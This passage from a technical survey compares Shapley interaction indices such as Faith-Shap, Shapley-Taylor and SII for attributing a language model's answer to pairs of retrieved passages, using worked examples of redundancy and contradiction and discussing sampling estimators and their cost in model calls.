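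| Index at k = 2 | Single, diminishing returns | Pair, diminishing returns | Single, increasing returns | Pair, increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.29 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 1.55 | −0.12 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.19 | 0.09 |

Tsai and colleagues expect single scores near 1 and pair scores near −0.1 in the first game, and positive pair scores in the second. Of the indices in the table, only the best-fit ones meet both expectations. The text of the preprint says that only the two Banzhaf indices detect the positive interaction, but its results also show a positive Faith-Shap score of 0.07.

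The differences come from very small groups. In the first game, the pair effect is −0.1 against every background of two or more players. It is −1.1 against a background of one player and +1.9 against the empty background, because two players can start the task and one cannot. Shapley-Taylor gives the empty background a weight of 2/11, enough to make the average positive, while Faith-Shap gives it a weight of 1/22. The table shows how this affects the predictions.

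| Number of players | v | Faith-Shap prediction | Shapley-Taylor prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.86 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 5.09 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Faith-Shap is much better than Shapley-Taylor for most groups but much worse for single players. The game suits Faith-Shap because the game's formula is a second-order function except for single players, and Faith-Shap looks for the closest second-order function. If the players were passages and a user wanted to know whether one passage is enough for the answer, Shapley-Taylor would correctly give 0, while Faith-Shap would give a value close to 1.

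In the second game, Shapley-Taylor's negative pair scores are consistent with its single scores. Eleven single scores of 3 add up to 33, but all eleven members together achieve only 17, so the pair scores must add up to −16. Two members together achieve 1.8, less than one member alone, so a pair does interfere when nobody else takes part. The right sign for a pair score depends on whether one cares about the first two members or about later additions.

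Tsai and colleagues also applied Faith-Shap to BERT, an older language model, which they used to classify film reviews. "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818, as one would expect, since never forgetting a film suggests it was memorable. This is a selected example, and the scores come from a lasso regression, so they only approximate Faith-Shap.

### Is best fit a more natural requirement?

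Tsai and colleagues find the interaction distribution axiom of Shapley-Taylor and the recursive axiom of SII less natural than Shapley's own axioms. Faith-Shap keeps Shapley's four axioms and adds only the requirement that the scores predict v well, which the Shapley value already meets for single passages. This is an advantage for predicting what happens when passages are removed.

But Faith-Shap also adds a requirement, because the four axioms allow many ways of averaging pair effects. It picks one by assuming that the scores should minimise a weighted sum of squared errors. Fumagalli and colleagues, writing after the Faith-Shap preprint, still describe the right way to extend the Shapley value to interactions as an open question.

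How faithful a model is also depends on the weights. Faith-Shap has the smallest error under weights that the axioms select, which may not match the prompts a user cares about. In the three-passage example, Faith-Shap matches the empty and full prompts exactly and misses the other six by 1/6, while Faith-Banzhaf misses all eight by 1/8. The sum of squared errors is 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/8 for Faith-Banzhaf, so Faith-Banzhaf fits better if every subset counts equally, but not if the empty and full prompts must be exact.

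A common test of such scores weights all ablations equally, which favours Faith-Banzhaf. Kang and colleagues measure how much of the variance in v a surrogate explains over 10,000 uniformly random ablations, and find that Faith-Banzhaf with large groups comes close to their own method on film reviews. Faith-Banzhaf minimises the error under this uniform weighting, so exact Faith-Shap scores of the same order can never do better on average. For a user who plans to cut one or two passages from a prompt of ten, a more relevant test would compare predicted and actual v on the 55 prompts that lack one or two passages.

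## Reading the scores on one question with four passages

Suppose a user asks which town the Orla pump comes from, and the search system returns four passages. Passage B states that Lindqvist makes the Orla pump. Passages A1, A2 and A3 each state, in different words, that Lindqvist makes all its pumps in Tarnby. This is a two-hop question, which takes two facts in sequence, and B is the bridge from the pump to its maker. The model answers "Tarnby" only if the prompt contains B and at least one of the three copies, so v is 1 for those prompts and 0 otherwise. Such repetition is common because the documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap in content, as Randl and colleagues note.

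### From pair effects to scores

The prompt has six pairs of two kinds. B and A1 have a pair effect of +1 when the background is empty, because the model then needs both passages. If another copy (A2 or A3) is in the background, the effect is 0, because A1 adds nothing whether or not B is there. The pair's score is therefore the weight that an index gives to the empty background. With four passages, this weight is 1/3 in SII, 1/2 in Shapley-Taylor and 3/10 in Faith-Shap.

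A1 and A2 have a pair effect of −1 when the background is B alone, and 0 otherwise. Without B, neither copy has any effect, and with both B and A3, the answer is already complete. Their score is therefore −1 times the weight of that single-passage background, which gives −1/6 in SII and Shapley-Taylor and −1/5 in Faith-Shap.

A passage's Shapley value is the fraction of arrival orders in which it completes the answer. B completes the answer in every order where it does not come first, so its value is 3/4. When B comes first, the next passage completes the answer, and each of the three copies is equally likely to be next, so each copy's value is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. In k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, a passage's single score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores.

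| Index | Each copy | B | B with a copy | Two copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 3/4 | no score | no score | 1 |
| SII | 1/12 | 3/4 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 3/2 |
| k-SII | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 2/15 | 3/10 | 3/10 | −1/5 | 1 |

The total counts three copies, three pairs of B with a copy, and three pairs of copies.

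### What a user would take from each row

Deleting all three copies loses the answer, just as deleting B does. From the Shapley values, though, a user would conclude that B contributed most and that the copies hardly matter, which is right for any one copy but wrong for the three together. The values would be the same if B independently added 3/4 to v and each copy independently added 1/12.

According to the SII row, a copy is worth more when B is in the prompt and less when another copy is. Under the recursive axiom, the score for a pair is one passage's Shapley value when the other is always present minus its value when the other is never present. A1's Shapley value is 1/3 if B is always present and 0 if B is never present, so the score for A1 and B is 1/3. A1's value is 0 if A2 is always present and 1/6 if A2 is never present, so the score for A1 and A2 is −1/6.

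In k-SII, each copy keeps its Shapley value because its three pair scores sum to zero. B's score falls to 1/4, which is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its three pair scores. B alone gives no support, although a user could easily read the 1/4 as meaning that B gives a quarter of the support on its own.

The Shapley-Taylor row is the easiest to put into words. No passage contributes anything alone, B contributes in combination with each copy, and the copies overlap. The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. B and any one copy are enough to produce the whole answer, but each of these pairs scores only 1/2. The three scores still add up to 3/2, and the negative scores for the overlaps between copies reduce that total by 1/2.

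Faith-Shap scores make most sense as predictions for prompts with some passages removed. For each of the three efficient indices, the table shows the sum of the scores of the passages and pairs that remain.

| Passages kept | v | k-SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and two copies | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| B and one copy | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
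| three copies | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

All three correctly predict that removing one copy does little harm, but none clearly predicts what happens when the prompt contains only B and a single copy, which is the shortest prompt that keeps the answer. Running the model once on that prompt would show what happens.

Tsai and colleagues argue that efficiency makes scores easier to interpret, because each score is then a group's contribution to a fixed total. But efficiency doesn't determine how much of that total goes to pairs. If a user asks how much of the answer comes from combining passages, the pair scores add up to 50 per cent of the total in k-SII, 100 per cent in Shapley-Taylor and 30 per cent in Faith-Shap, although all three indices are efficient. Such a percentage means little unless the analyst also names the index.

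### Redundancy fades as copies multiply

The copies' negative scores are small even though only one of the three copies is needed. To see how the number of copies affects the scores, we can leave out the bridge and suppose that any one of m passages is enough for the answer. Each pair then gets the following score.

| Number of copies | SII: −1/(m − 1) | Shapley-Taylor: −2/m | Faith-Shap: −6/(m(m + 1)) | Faith-Banzhaf: −1/2^(m − 2) |
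|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.111 | −0.200 | −0.055 | −0.004 |

Adding irrelevant passages to the prompt does not change these scores, but adding copies of a relevant passage does. With more copies, removing any one of them matters less, yet the score for each pair of copies, which is meant to indicate this redundancy, moves towards zero. Ranking pairs by the size of their scores therefore puts a fact that appears twice above one that appears ten times.

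Adding up the scores within a suspected group helps with some indices. Ten copies form 45 pairs, whose Shapley-Taylor scores sum to −9, the negative of the number of superfluous copies. The sum is −5 in SII, about −2.5 in Faith-Shap and only −0.18 in Faith-Banzhaf.

As copies are added, the score between two copies shrinks faster if they depend on a bridge, B, because their pair effect is then −1 only when B is present and every other copy is absent. With B and ten copies, two copies score −1/90 in SII, a tenth of their score without B. They score −1/55 in Shapley-Taylor and −1/110 in Faith-Shap. B's score with each copy shrinks less, to 1/10 in SII, 2/11 in Shapley-Taylor and 1/22 in Faith-Shap. The bridge can therefore still be detected when the repetition is too weak to distinguish from measurement noise.

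### When any two of three passages suffice

Some models may give an answer only when more than one passage supports it. Suppose three passages each state directly that the pump comes from Tarnby, and the model gives that answer only if at least two of them are present. Any two of these passages have a pair effect of +1 when the third is absent, because the model needs both, and −1 when the third is present, because the model then needs only one of them.

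SII and Faith-Shap weight these two backgrounds equally, so every pair scores 0. Shapley-Taylor weights the empty background by 2/3 and the other by 1/3, so every pair scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A score of zero therefore means that the pair effects average to zero, but the passages may still affect each other.

In SII and Faith-Shap, each passage also has a single score of 1/3, as it would if each independently added 1/3 to v. Shapley-Taylor distinguishes these two cases, but it gives the same scores here as when all three passages are necessary.

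Dhamdhere and colleagues show that SII pair scores are also zero in larger games where half the players are enough. If the model needs at least q of n passages, the pair effect is +1 against backgrounds of q − 2 passages and −1 against backgrounds of q − 1. SII gives every size of background the same total weight, so the two effects cancel for any q from 2 to n − 1. Faith-Shap gives medium-sized backgrounds more weight, so they cancel exactly only when q is halfway between 2 and n − 1. With four passages, each pair's Faith-Shap score is −0.1 if any two passages are enough and +0.1 if any three are.

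With the bridge B back in the prompt, the SII scores can mislead a user who wants to shorten it. Suppose the model needs B and at least two of the three copies. The SII score is still 1/3 for B with a copy and −1/6 for two copies, exactly as when one copy was enough, but the user can now delete only one copy instead of two. The Shapley values differ between the two cases and are now 1/6 for each copy and 1/2 for B, but the user can't tell from them how many copies to keep. Listing the smallest and largest pair effects beside the average would show that two copies sometimes reinforce each other.

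### Repetition or contradiction

When both passages support the answer, a negative pair score means they overlap. The table covers the cases where one or both passages work against the answer. With only two passages, every index gives the same pair score.

| Situation | v(none) | v(A) | v(C) | v(A and C) | Shapley values | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C repeats A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
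| C contradicts A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 and −1/2 | −1 |
| A and C both contradict the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 and −1/2 | +1 |

The first two pairs have the same score, but C has a positive Shapley value when it repeats A and a negative one when it contradicts A. In k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, C's single score is 1 for the repetition and 0 for the contradiction. The last row shows why the sign of the pair score alone is unreliable even for repetition. The model answers correctly without either passage, and either one is enough to make it answer incorrectly. The passages are redundant, yet their pair score is positive. The pair score has the opposite sign to both single scores, which marks the passages as redundant.

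Dhamdhere and colleagues' experiments on film reviews show two kinds of negative interaction. In a sentence that praises several singers, a pair of words scored −0.224, which they note is opposite in sign to the words' own effects. They call this pattern complementarity, although most of the literature would call it redundancy or substitution. In another sentence, the word "terrific" was part of an interaction of −0.545, which they attribute to the model discounting praise in the third person.

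The second row of the table cannot arise if the analyst scores the model's own response to the full prompt, because in that row the model does not give the scored answer when it sees both passages. It can arise when the analyst scores a different answer, such as a correct one that the model missed. A passage can contradict the model's own answer only if the rest of the prompt outweighs it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* gives an everyday example, in which someone asks the way to a café and turns left because two people give directions that end in a left turn, even though a third says to go right.

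Suppose a walker goes left if one person says "left" and nobody disagrees, is undecided if one person says "left" and one says "right", and goes left if two say "left" and one says "right". A1 and A2 say "left" and C says "right". In Shapley-Taylor, A1 and A2 each have a single score of 1, C has 0, and all three pairs score −1/3. The pair scores don't distinguish the repetition (A1 and A2) from the two contradictions (C with A1 and C with A2), but C's single score shows which pairs involve a contradiction. In SII, k-SII and Faith-Shap, A1 and A2 each have a single score of 2/3, C has −1/3, and every pair scores 0, so only C's single score reflects its opposition.

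Single scores can be ambiguous too. A passage denying that the pump comes from Tarnby still mentions Tarnby, which may make that answer more probable when the model sees no other passage. Suppose v is 0 with no passages, 0.9 with A alone, 0.3 with the denial alone and 0.6 with both. The pair effect is −0.6, and the denial's Shapley value is 0. Its Shapley-Taylor single score is 0.3, which a weak repetition of A could also have. Comparing v for both passages with v for A alone distinguishes a denial from a repetition, because adding the denial lowers v from 0.9 to 0.6 and adding a repetition should not lower it.

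### Which passage depends on which

A pair's score is the same whichever passage is named first. In the four-passage prompt, the dependence is one-sided because a copy is useless without B, but B is still useful without any particular copy. The recursive axiom gives the pair's SII score as the difference between two Shapley values, and the subtraction removes this one-sidedness.

| Passage | Value when the other is always present | Value when the other is never present | Difference |
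|---|---|---|---|
| A1, with B as the other | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, with A1 as the other | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A1 loses all its value without B, but B keeps two thirds of its value without A1. An analyst who has v for every subset can report these values alongside the pair score without another model call.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, propose directed scores. They take any method that scores single inputs and treat the score of input i as the value function of a new game, in which the other inputs are the players and i is always present. The directed score from j to i is j's Shapley value in this game, so it measures how much j changes the score of i. The original score of i is the sum of its score when it is the only input and the directed scores from the other inputs to i.

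If the original scores are Shapley values, the method breaks down the four-passage example readably. B's value of 3/4 is the sum of 0 for B alone and 1/4 from each copy. A1's value of 1/12 is the sum of 0 for A1 alone, 1/4 from B, and −1/12 from each of the other copies. But B contributes as much to A1's value as A1 contributes to B's, so this version does not show that A1 depends on B more than B depends on A1. Baniecki and colleagues note that the two directed scores of a pair are equal by design, and prove that they add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score.

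The scores in the two directions can differ when the original scores come from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with the function x₁ + x₁x₂², using scores that multiply each input by its gradient. The directed score from x₁ to x₂ is twice the score from x₂ to x₁, because differentiating the square produces a factor of 2. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, as with passages that are absent or present, x₂² equals x₂, so ablations cannot detect the square. The asymmetry comes from how the function curves between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show that one input is useless without the other.

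They also applied the method to single tokens in prompts for Gemma 3, a language model from Google, using a technique that traces the output back through the network's layers. In a medical prompt, the presence of "embolism" made "pulmonary" matter more to the model, but the presence of "pulmonary" made "embolism" matter less. A single score for the pair could not show that these two influences had opposite signs. Baniecki and colleagues describe their language-model analysis as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and say that a rigorous comparison of methods would also need to measure how faithful the scores are to the model.

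### Giving redundant passages no credit

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* handles repeated text differently. Its method, RISE, scores single passages rather than pairs, and credits each passage only for information about the output that the rest of the prompt does not supply. It measures this with conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the output when all the other passages are already known. RISE then divides each passage's amount by the sum over all passages, so the scores add up to 1.

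If the three copies in the four-passage prompt were exact duplicates, each would score zero and B would get all the credit. A user who deleted every passage that scored zero would keep only B and lose the answer. Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness. RISE prevents repetition from inflating a fact's importance, but it can remove the fact from the explanation.

This result differs from the paper's account of the café example, in which the first person to say "left" is expected to get most of the credit and the second almost none. One of the paper's corollaries, however, gives exact duplicates zero each. That corollary also conflicts with the paper's proposition that adding a redundant passage leaves all the original scores unchanged. If the prompt contains one essential passage and someone adds an exact copy, the original's score falls to zero.

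The example also shows that repetition is sometimes necessary. If the walker needs two voices for "left" to outweigh one for "right", silencing either of the two changes the outcome, even though someone who has heard one learns nothing new from the other's words. A passage can therefore be redundant when measured by its mutual information with another passage, yet essential when tested by removing it from the prompt.

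The experiments give little support for preferring RISE. On 20 SQuAD questions with added duplicates and paraphrases, the paper measured how far credit spreads over duplicates, where lower is better. Attention weights did best with 0.29, compared with 0.50 for RISE and 0.73 for scores based on removing parts of the prompt. In a second test, with 30 examples and the older model GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results to every printed digit. The paper also shows a prompt in which removal-based scores gave 92 per cent of the credit to the question itself. This doesn't happen when only the passages are players and the question always stays in the prompt.

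### From six pairs to thousands

Four passages form only six pairs, so a user can read the scores one by one. Twenty passages form 190 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a display has to summarise the scores or show only some of them. The shapiq package of Muschalik and colleagues offers bar charts and a network plot, which draws passages as points and joins interacting pairs with lines. In the four-passage example, three lines for positive scores would connect B to the copies, and three lines for negative scores would join the copies in a triangle. This pattern is easier to recognise in a plot than in a list, but it would probably no longer be visible among 190 lines.

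*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) arranges scores based on SII in a matrix. It splits each pair's score equally between two cells, and each passage's diagonal cell holds the rest of its Shapley value. These are the example's k-SII scores in that form.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/12 | −1/12 | −1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| A2 | −1/12 | 1/12 | −1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
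| A3 | −1/12 | −1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each row adds up to that passage's Shapley value, and the whole matrix adds up to 1. The copies are easy to spot because their rows follow the same pattern. The cell for two different passages holds half their pair score, so the cell for B and A1 is 1/6 and their pair score is 1/3.

Efficiency is useful when a display leaves out small scores. Suppose a prompt contains B and ten copies, and a chart of k-SII scores shows only those above 0.05 in absolute value. It would show B at 0.41 and the ten pairs of B and a copy at 0.1 each, for a total of 1.41. Since v rises by only 1, the reader can tell that the omitted scores sum to −0.41, most of which comes from the 45 pairs of copies. SII scores can't be checked this way. Even with an efficient index, omitted scores of opposite sign may cancel, so a small remainder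 doesn't prove that the chart is complete.

Another approach is to score groups. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) gives an example where a model predicts bicycle rentals from ten features and a full list of interactions has 751 nonzero scores. The paper's method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups that don't overlap and gives each group one score. It searches for groups whose separate values add up to nearly the full prediction, and adds a penalty for every pair of features in the same group. In the rental example it found two interacting groups, one describing a dry day that was fairly warm for winter and the other a Saturday with little wind.

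In the four-passage prompt, the best division under a small penalty groups B with one copy and leaves the other two copies ungrouped. The group scores 1 and the remaining copies score 0, so the prediction is exact and only one pair incurs the penalty. The user can see from these scores which two passages to keep, but not that the choice of copy is arbitrary and either of the others could replace it.

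To save time, iSHAP tests whether the average pair effect of two features differs from zero. It groups features only if they are connected by a chain of pairs that pass this test. In the prompt where any two of three passages suffice, the average is zero if all backgrounds count equally, so iSHAP would leave the passages separate and give each a score of 1/3. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss such cases. The pair effect in iSHAP has the opposite sign to the one in shapiq, so a positive value indicates overlap.

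It is less clear whether people understand displays of interactions. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes interactions among several features as hard to visualise and understand, and calls for user studies. Three studies of people are relevant, though none tested pair scores for passages.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) asked 34 people recruited online to divide the credit for a predicted disease risk between two symptoms, fever and cough. Most often they split it equally, as the Shapley value does. But they could enter only one number for each symptom, so the result does not show whether they would have given separate credit to the combination.

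*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, reports that only a few participants correctly read a heatmap of how two features jointly affect a prediction. Participants wanted to choose which pairs to look at, and the framework recommends that software suggest the pairs with significant interactions. For retrieved passages, software could let the user click on one passage and see only its strongest partners. With 20 passages, this would narrow the choice from 190 pairs to the 19 that include the selected passage, and the software would show the strongest of those.

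*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool for machine-learning experts that adds features to an explanation one at a time and shows how each changes the prediction. An optional view separates a feature's own effect from its interaction with the features already chosen. Like a pair score, this interaction is an effect beyond what the features achieve separately. Kleinau and colleagues ran a user study with experts to demonstrate that the tool is helpful and usable, but the tool plots curves for tabular data, so the result may not carry over to scores for pairs of passages. Muschalik and colleagues warn that users may misread interaction scores because of information overload or because the analyst chose the wrong index. They recommend k-SII as a good default for shapiq, but a user who applied it to the four-passage prompt would have to understand why B scores 1/4 when B alone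 does nothing.

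## Estimating pair scores with a limited number of model calls

The exact scores for the four-passage prompt required 16 model calls (evaluations of v(S)), one for each subset of the passages. Each additional passage doubles the number of calls, so ten passages require 1,024 and twenty require 1,048,576. With more than ten or twelve passages, an analyst usually has to estimate the scores from a sample of subsets.

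The number of scores grows much more slowly. A surrogate with a term for each passage and each pair has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 coefficients, which is 211 for twenty passages and 5,051 for a hundred. A least-squares fit needs at least as many calls as coefficients to have a unique solution. For twenty passages, the practical question is how accurate the scores can be with a few hundred to a few thousand calls.

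### What a call costs

Suppose a prompt has 20 passages of 500 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens in total. If the analyst keeps each passage with probability 1/2, the average subset has 5,000 tokens. Running 1,000 random subsets takes about 5 million tokens, and running every subset takes about 5.2 billion.

Prefix caching reduces this computation. Most language models process a prompt from left to right, so their internal state after the first few passages doesn't depend on later ones. Two prompts that begin with the same passages can therefore share the computation for those passages. If the analyst runs every subset, the model only has to process the last passage of each one, because the passages before it form a smaller subset that the model has already processed. The figures in the table apply when the cache can hold every prefix, and they exclude the instructions, the question and the response.

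| Prompts | Calls | Tokens without caching | Tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| every subset | 1,048,576 | 5.2 billion | 524 million |
| random subsets | 1,000 | 5 million | 2.8 million |
| full prompt, and all prompts that lack one or two passages | 211 | 1.9 million | 0.7 million |

Caching saves less than half the work for random subsets, because few of them still match after the first ten passages. The model can't reuse its work on a passage if the text before it has changed, so shuffling or renumbering the passages for each call removes most of the saving. The question and the response usually come after the passages, so the model has to process them again in every call.

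If the model writes a new answer for each subset, generating the answers takes extra computation. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) reduces this by storing all the answers seen so far in a tree. For a new subset, the model first checks in a single pass whether its answer is already in the tree, and generates one token by token only if it isn't. This saves computation because most ablated prompts produce the same answer as an earlier one. Together with faster ways of computing attention, this method reduced the time needed to compute Shapley values for whole documents to seconds. The paper does not compute pair scores, but these need the same kind of model calls.

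Merging passages is a simpler way to save calls. If the analyst joins the 20 passages into ten blocks of two, exact scores for the blocks take 1,024 calls and about as many tokens as 1,000 random subsets of the original passages. However, the scores can't show interactions between the two passages in a block.

### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling directly follows the definitions of SII and the Shapley-Taylor index. For SII, the analyst shuffles the passages and measures the pair effect of each two adjacent passages, with the passages before them as context. With 20 passages, one order measures 19 of the 190 pairs and takes 38 calls besides those for the empty and full prompts. Each pair is adjacent in a tenth of all orders, so an average of ten measurements per pair takes 100 orders, or about 3,800 calls.

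For Shapley-Taylor, each order of the passages gives an effect for all 190 pairs. One order takes 189 calls beyond those for the empty prompt, the full prompt and the 20 single passages, which all orders share. This is about one call per pair effect, compared with two for SII.

Permutation sampling always measures complete pair effects. If two passages contribute additively, every measurement is zero, so the estimate has no sampling error. But each model call improves the estimates for only a few pairs.

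### Using every call for every pair

Fumagalli and colleagues designed SHAP-IQ to use each call for all pairs at once. They rewrite a pair's score as a sum over all subsets S:

score(i, j) = Σ ± w(S without i and j) × v(S).

Here w(T) is the index's weight for background T. The sign is positive if S contains both passages or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. Every value v(S) appears in the sum for every pair, so one call on a 20-passage prompt updates all 190 scores.

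The method has three steps.

1. Draw a subset S with a known probability p(S) and run the model on it.
2. For each pair, multiply v(S) − v(no passages) by ± w / p(S).
3. Average these products over all draws.

Dividing by p(S) corrects for some subsets being more likely to be sampled than others, so the estimate is right on average. The spread of the products also gives an error estimate for each pair.

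A single product can be far from the true score. Suppose a prompt has 20 passages, passage C alone determines the response, and every subset size is equally likely. The SII score for A and B is then 0. A ten-passage subset that contains C adds a product of +4.67 if it contains both A and B or neither, and −4.2 if it contains only one. These products cancel only on average, so the typical error is still about 0.17 after 1,000 draws and about 0.05 after 10,000, on a scale where two jointly necessary passages score 1. Permutation sampling would give exactly 0 from the first measurement.

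SHAP-IQ reduces the error by running every subset of a given size when random sampling would otherwise make more draws of that size than there are subsets. For 20 passages and 1,000 calls, this covers all the prompts with one passage or 19, and lowers the typical error in the example to 0.15. Fumagalli and colleagues found that the sizes run in full can be enough on their own. Their plot of k-SII scores for groups of up to four was more accurate without the random draws.

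SHAP-IQ estimated SII more accurately than permutation sampling on both models tested, an image classifier and a small language model that rated the sentiment of 50 film reviews of 14 words each. It also did better on the Shapley-Taylor scores of groups of three words. Apparently, the benefit of updating every score with every model call outweighed the noisier measurements.

*SVARM-IQ* (2024) also uses each model call for every pair, but it groups similar prompts and averages each group separately. For each pair, it groups the calls by how many other passages are present and by whether the prompt contains both members of the pair, only the first, only the second or neither. With 20 passages, the number of other passages can take 19 values, with four cases for each, so every pair has 76 averages of v. The algorithm draws a subset size, draws a random subset of that size, runs the model once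 and updates one average for every pair. Finally, for each number of other passages, it combines the four averages in the same way as a pair effect and applies the index's weights to the results.

This removes the errors caused by v changing with the number of passages. If v depended only on that number, as when the model needs any three of 20 equivalent passages, a single draw would make each average exact, while SHAP-IQ would still be noisy. But 1,000 calls spread over 76 averages leave only about 13 for each, so individual averages can still be imprecise.

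The choice of index affects only the last step, so an analyst can use the same model calls to compute pair scores for SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Comparing these scores shows whether a conclusion depends on the index.

### Fitting the scores by regression

An analyst can estimate Faith-Shap scores by fitting the second-order model to a sample of subsets. Tsai and colleagues draw subsets with probability proportional to their weights in the Faith-Shap objective. As in SHAP-IQ, each model call contributes to all the scores.

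However, sampling error here comes only from the part of v that a second-order model can't fit, whereas in SHAP-IQ it comes from all of v. If no group of three or more passages interacts, 211 suitable calls are therefore enough to determine every score for 20 passages exactly.

This difference probably explains two results from Fumagalli and colleagues. Regression estimated the Faith-Shap scores of three-word groups better than SHAP-IQ did on the film reviews, but SHAP-IQ estimated the pair scores better on an artificial game with 30 players. That game adds up the effects of 50 random groups, most of them large, so a second-order model leaves much of v unexplained.

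In the same paper, they considered it unlikely that SII could also come from a regression, but Muschalik and colleagues report that it can. The pair scores of SII, and so those of k-SII at k = 2, also minimise a weighted squared error, with slightly different weights from Faith-Shap's. KernelSHAP-IQ uses this result to estimate SII by regression. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* describes KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate but demanding, because it needs enough model calls to fit all the interaction terms.

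The estimators in shapiq cover the indices as follows.

| Estimator | SII and k-SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | yes | yes | no |
| SHAP-IQ | yes | yes | largest groups only |
| SVARM-IQ | yes | yes | largest groups only |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | yes | no | no |
| Faith-Shap regression | no | no | yes |

At k = 2, the largest groups are the pairs, and the missing single scores can be computed from the Shapley values and the pair scores.

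### Does Faith-Shap need fewer calls?

Tsai and colleagues counted how many model calls each index needed before the mean squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001, or a typical error of about 0.03. They used 50 film reviews of 15 words each, scored by the language model BERT, and records from a bank's marketing campaign, each with 17 features. They computed the true scores from every subset of words or features.

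| Index | Estimator | Film reviews | Bank records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | lasso regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The experiment changes both the index and the estimator, so it doesn't show that Faith-Shap scores inherently need fewer model calls. Fumagalli and colleagues later estimated SII more accurately than permutation sampling did on similar reviews, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the estimator. Using SVARM-IQ for all three indices would be a fairer test.

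The same absolute error also matters more for an index with smaller scores. If ten passages state the same fact, each pair scores −0.055 in Faith-Shap and −0.2 in Shapley-Taylor, so a typical error of 0.03 could hide the redundancy in Faith-Shap but not in Shapley-Taylor. The lasso also sets small scores to zero, which lowers the average error if most pairs of words barely interact.

The result is still a rough guide to the number of calls Faith-Shap needs. A second-order model of 15 words has 121 coefficients, so 887 calls are about seven per coefficient. At the same rate, 20 passages would take about 1,500 calls, or 7.7 million tokens without caching. Long passages may interact more strongly than the words of a short review, and the fit would then need more calls.

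### PolySHAP: interaction terms for better single scores

KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, fits a linear surrogate without interaction terms. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add these terms in *PolySHAP*. After the fit, each passage's Shapley value is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to. They prove that these values become exact as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ subsets, whichever groups the surrogate includes, so PolySHAP needs no later correction for what the surrogate leaves out.

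The method returns only scores for single passages. But if the surrogate includes all the pairs and no larger groups, its coefficients are estimates of the second-order Faith-Shap scores, so an analyst can read the pair scores from the surrogate before the method converts them into single-passage scores.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco also explain why paired sampling, a common technique, works. In this method, the analyst runs the model on each chosen subset of passages and on its complement, the passages left out. The researchers prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same Shapley values as a surrogate with all the pair terms, if the sample is large enough to fit both.

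A short calculation shows the reason. Let xᵢ be 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is absent. A pair with coefficient w contributes w xᵢxⱼ to a prompt and w(1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ) to the complement. The difference between these contributions is

w xᵢxⱼ − w(1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ) = w(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1).

This is linear in xᵢ and xⱼ and equals the difference that two single-passage coefficients of w/2 would produce. A linear surrogate therefore splits the interaction equally between the two passages, as the Shapley value does.

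Paired sampling is efficient for single scores, but the same property makes it less efficient for pair scores. In a second-order fit, the difference between the values measured for two complementary prompts depends only on the passages' Shapley values, so only the sum of the two measured values contains information about individual pairs. Each complementary pair of calls therefore gives only one equation for the pair coefficients. With 20 passages, a unique fit takes at least 382 calls, compared with 211 without pairing.

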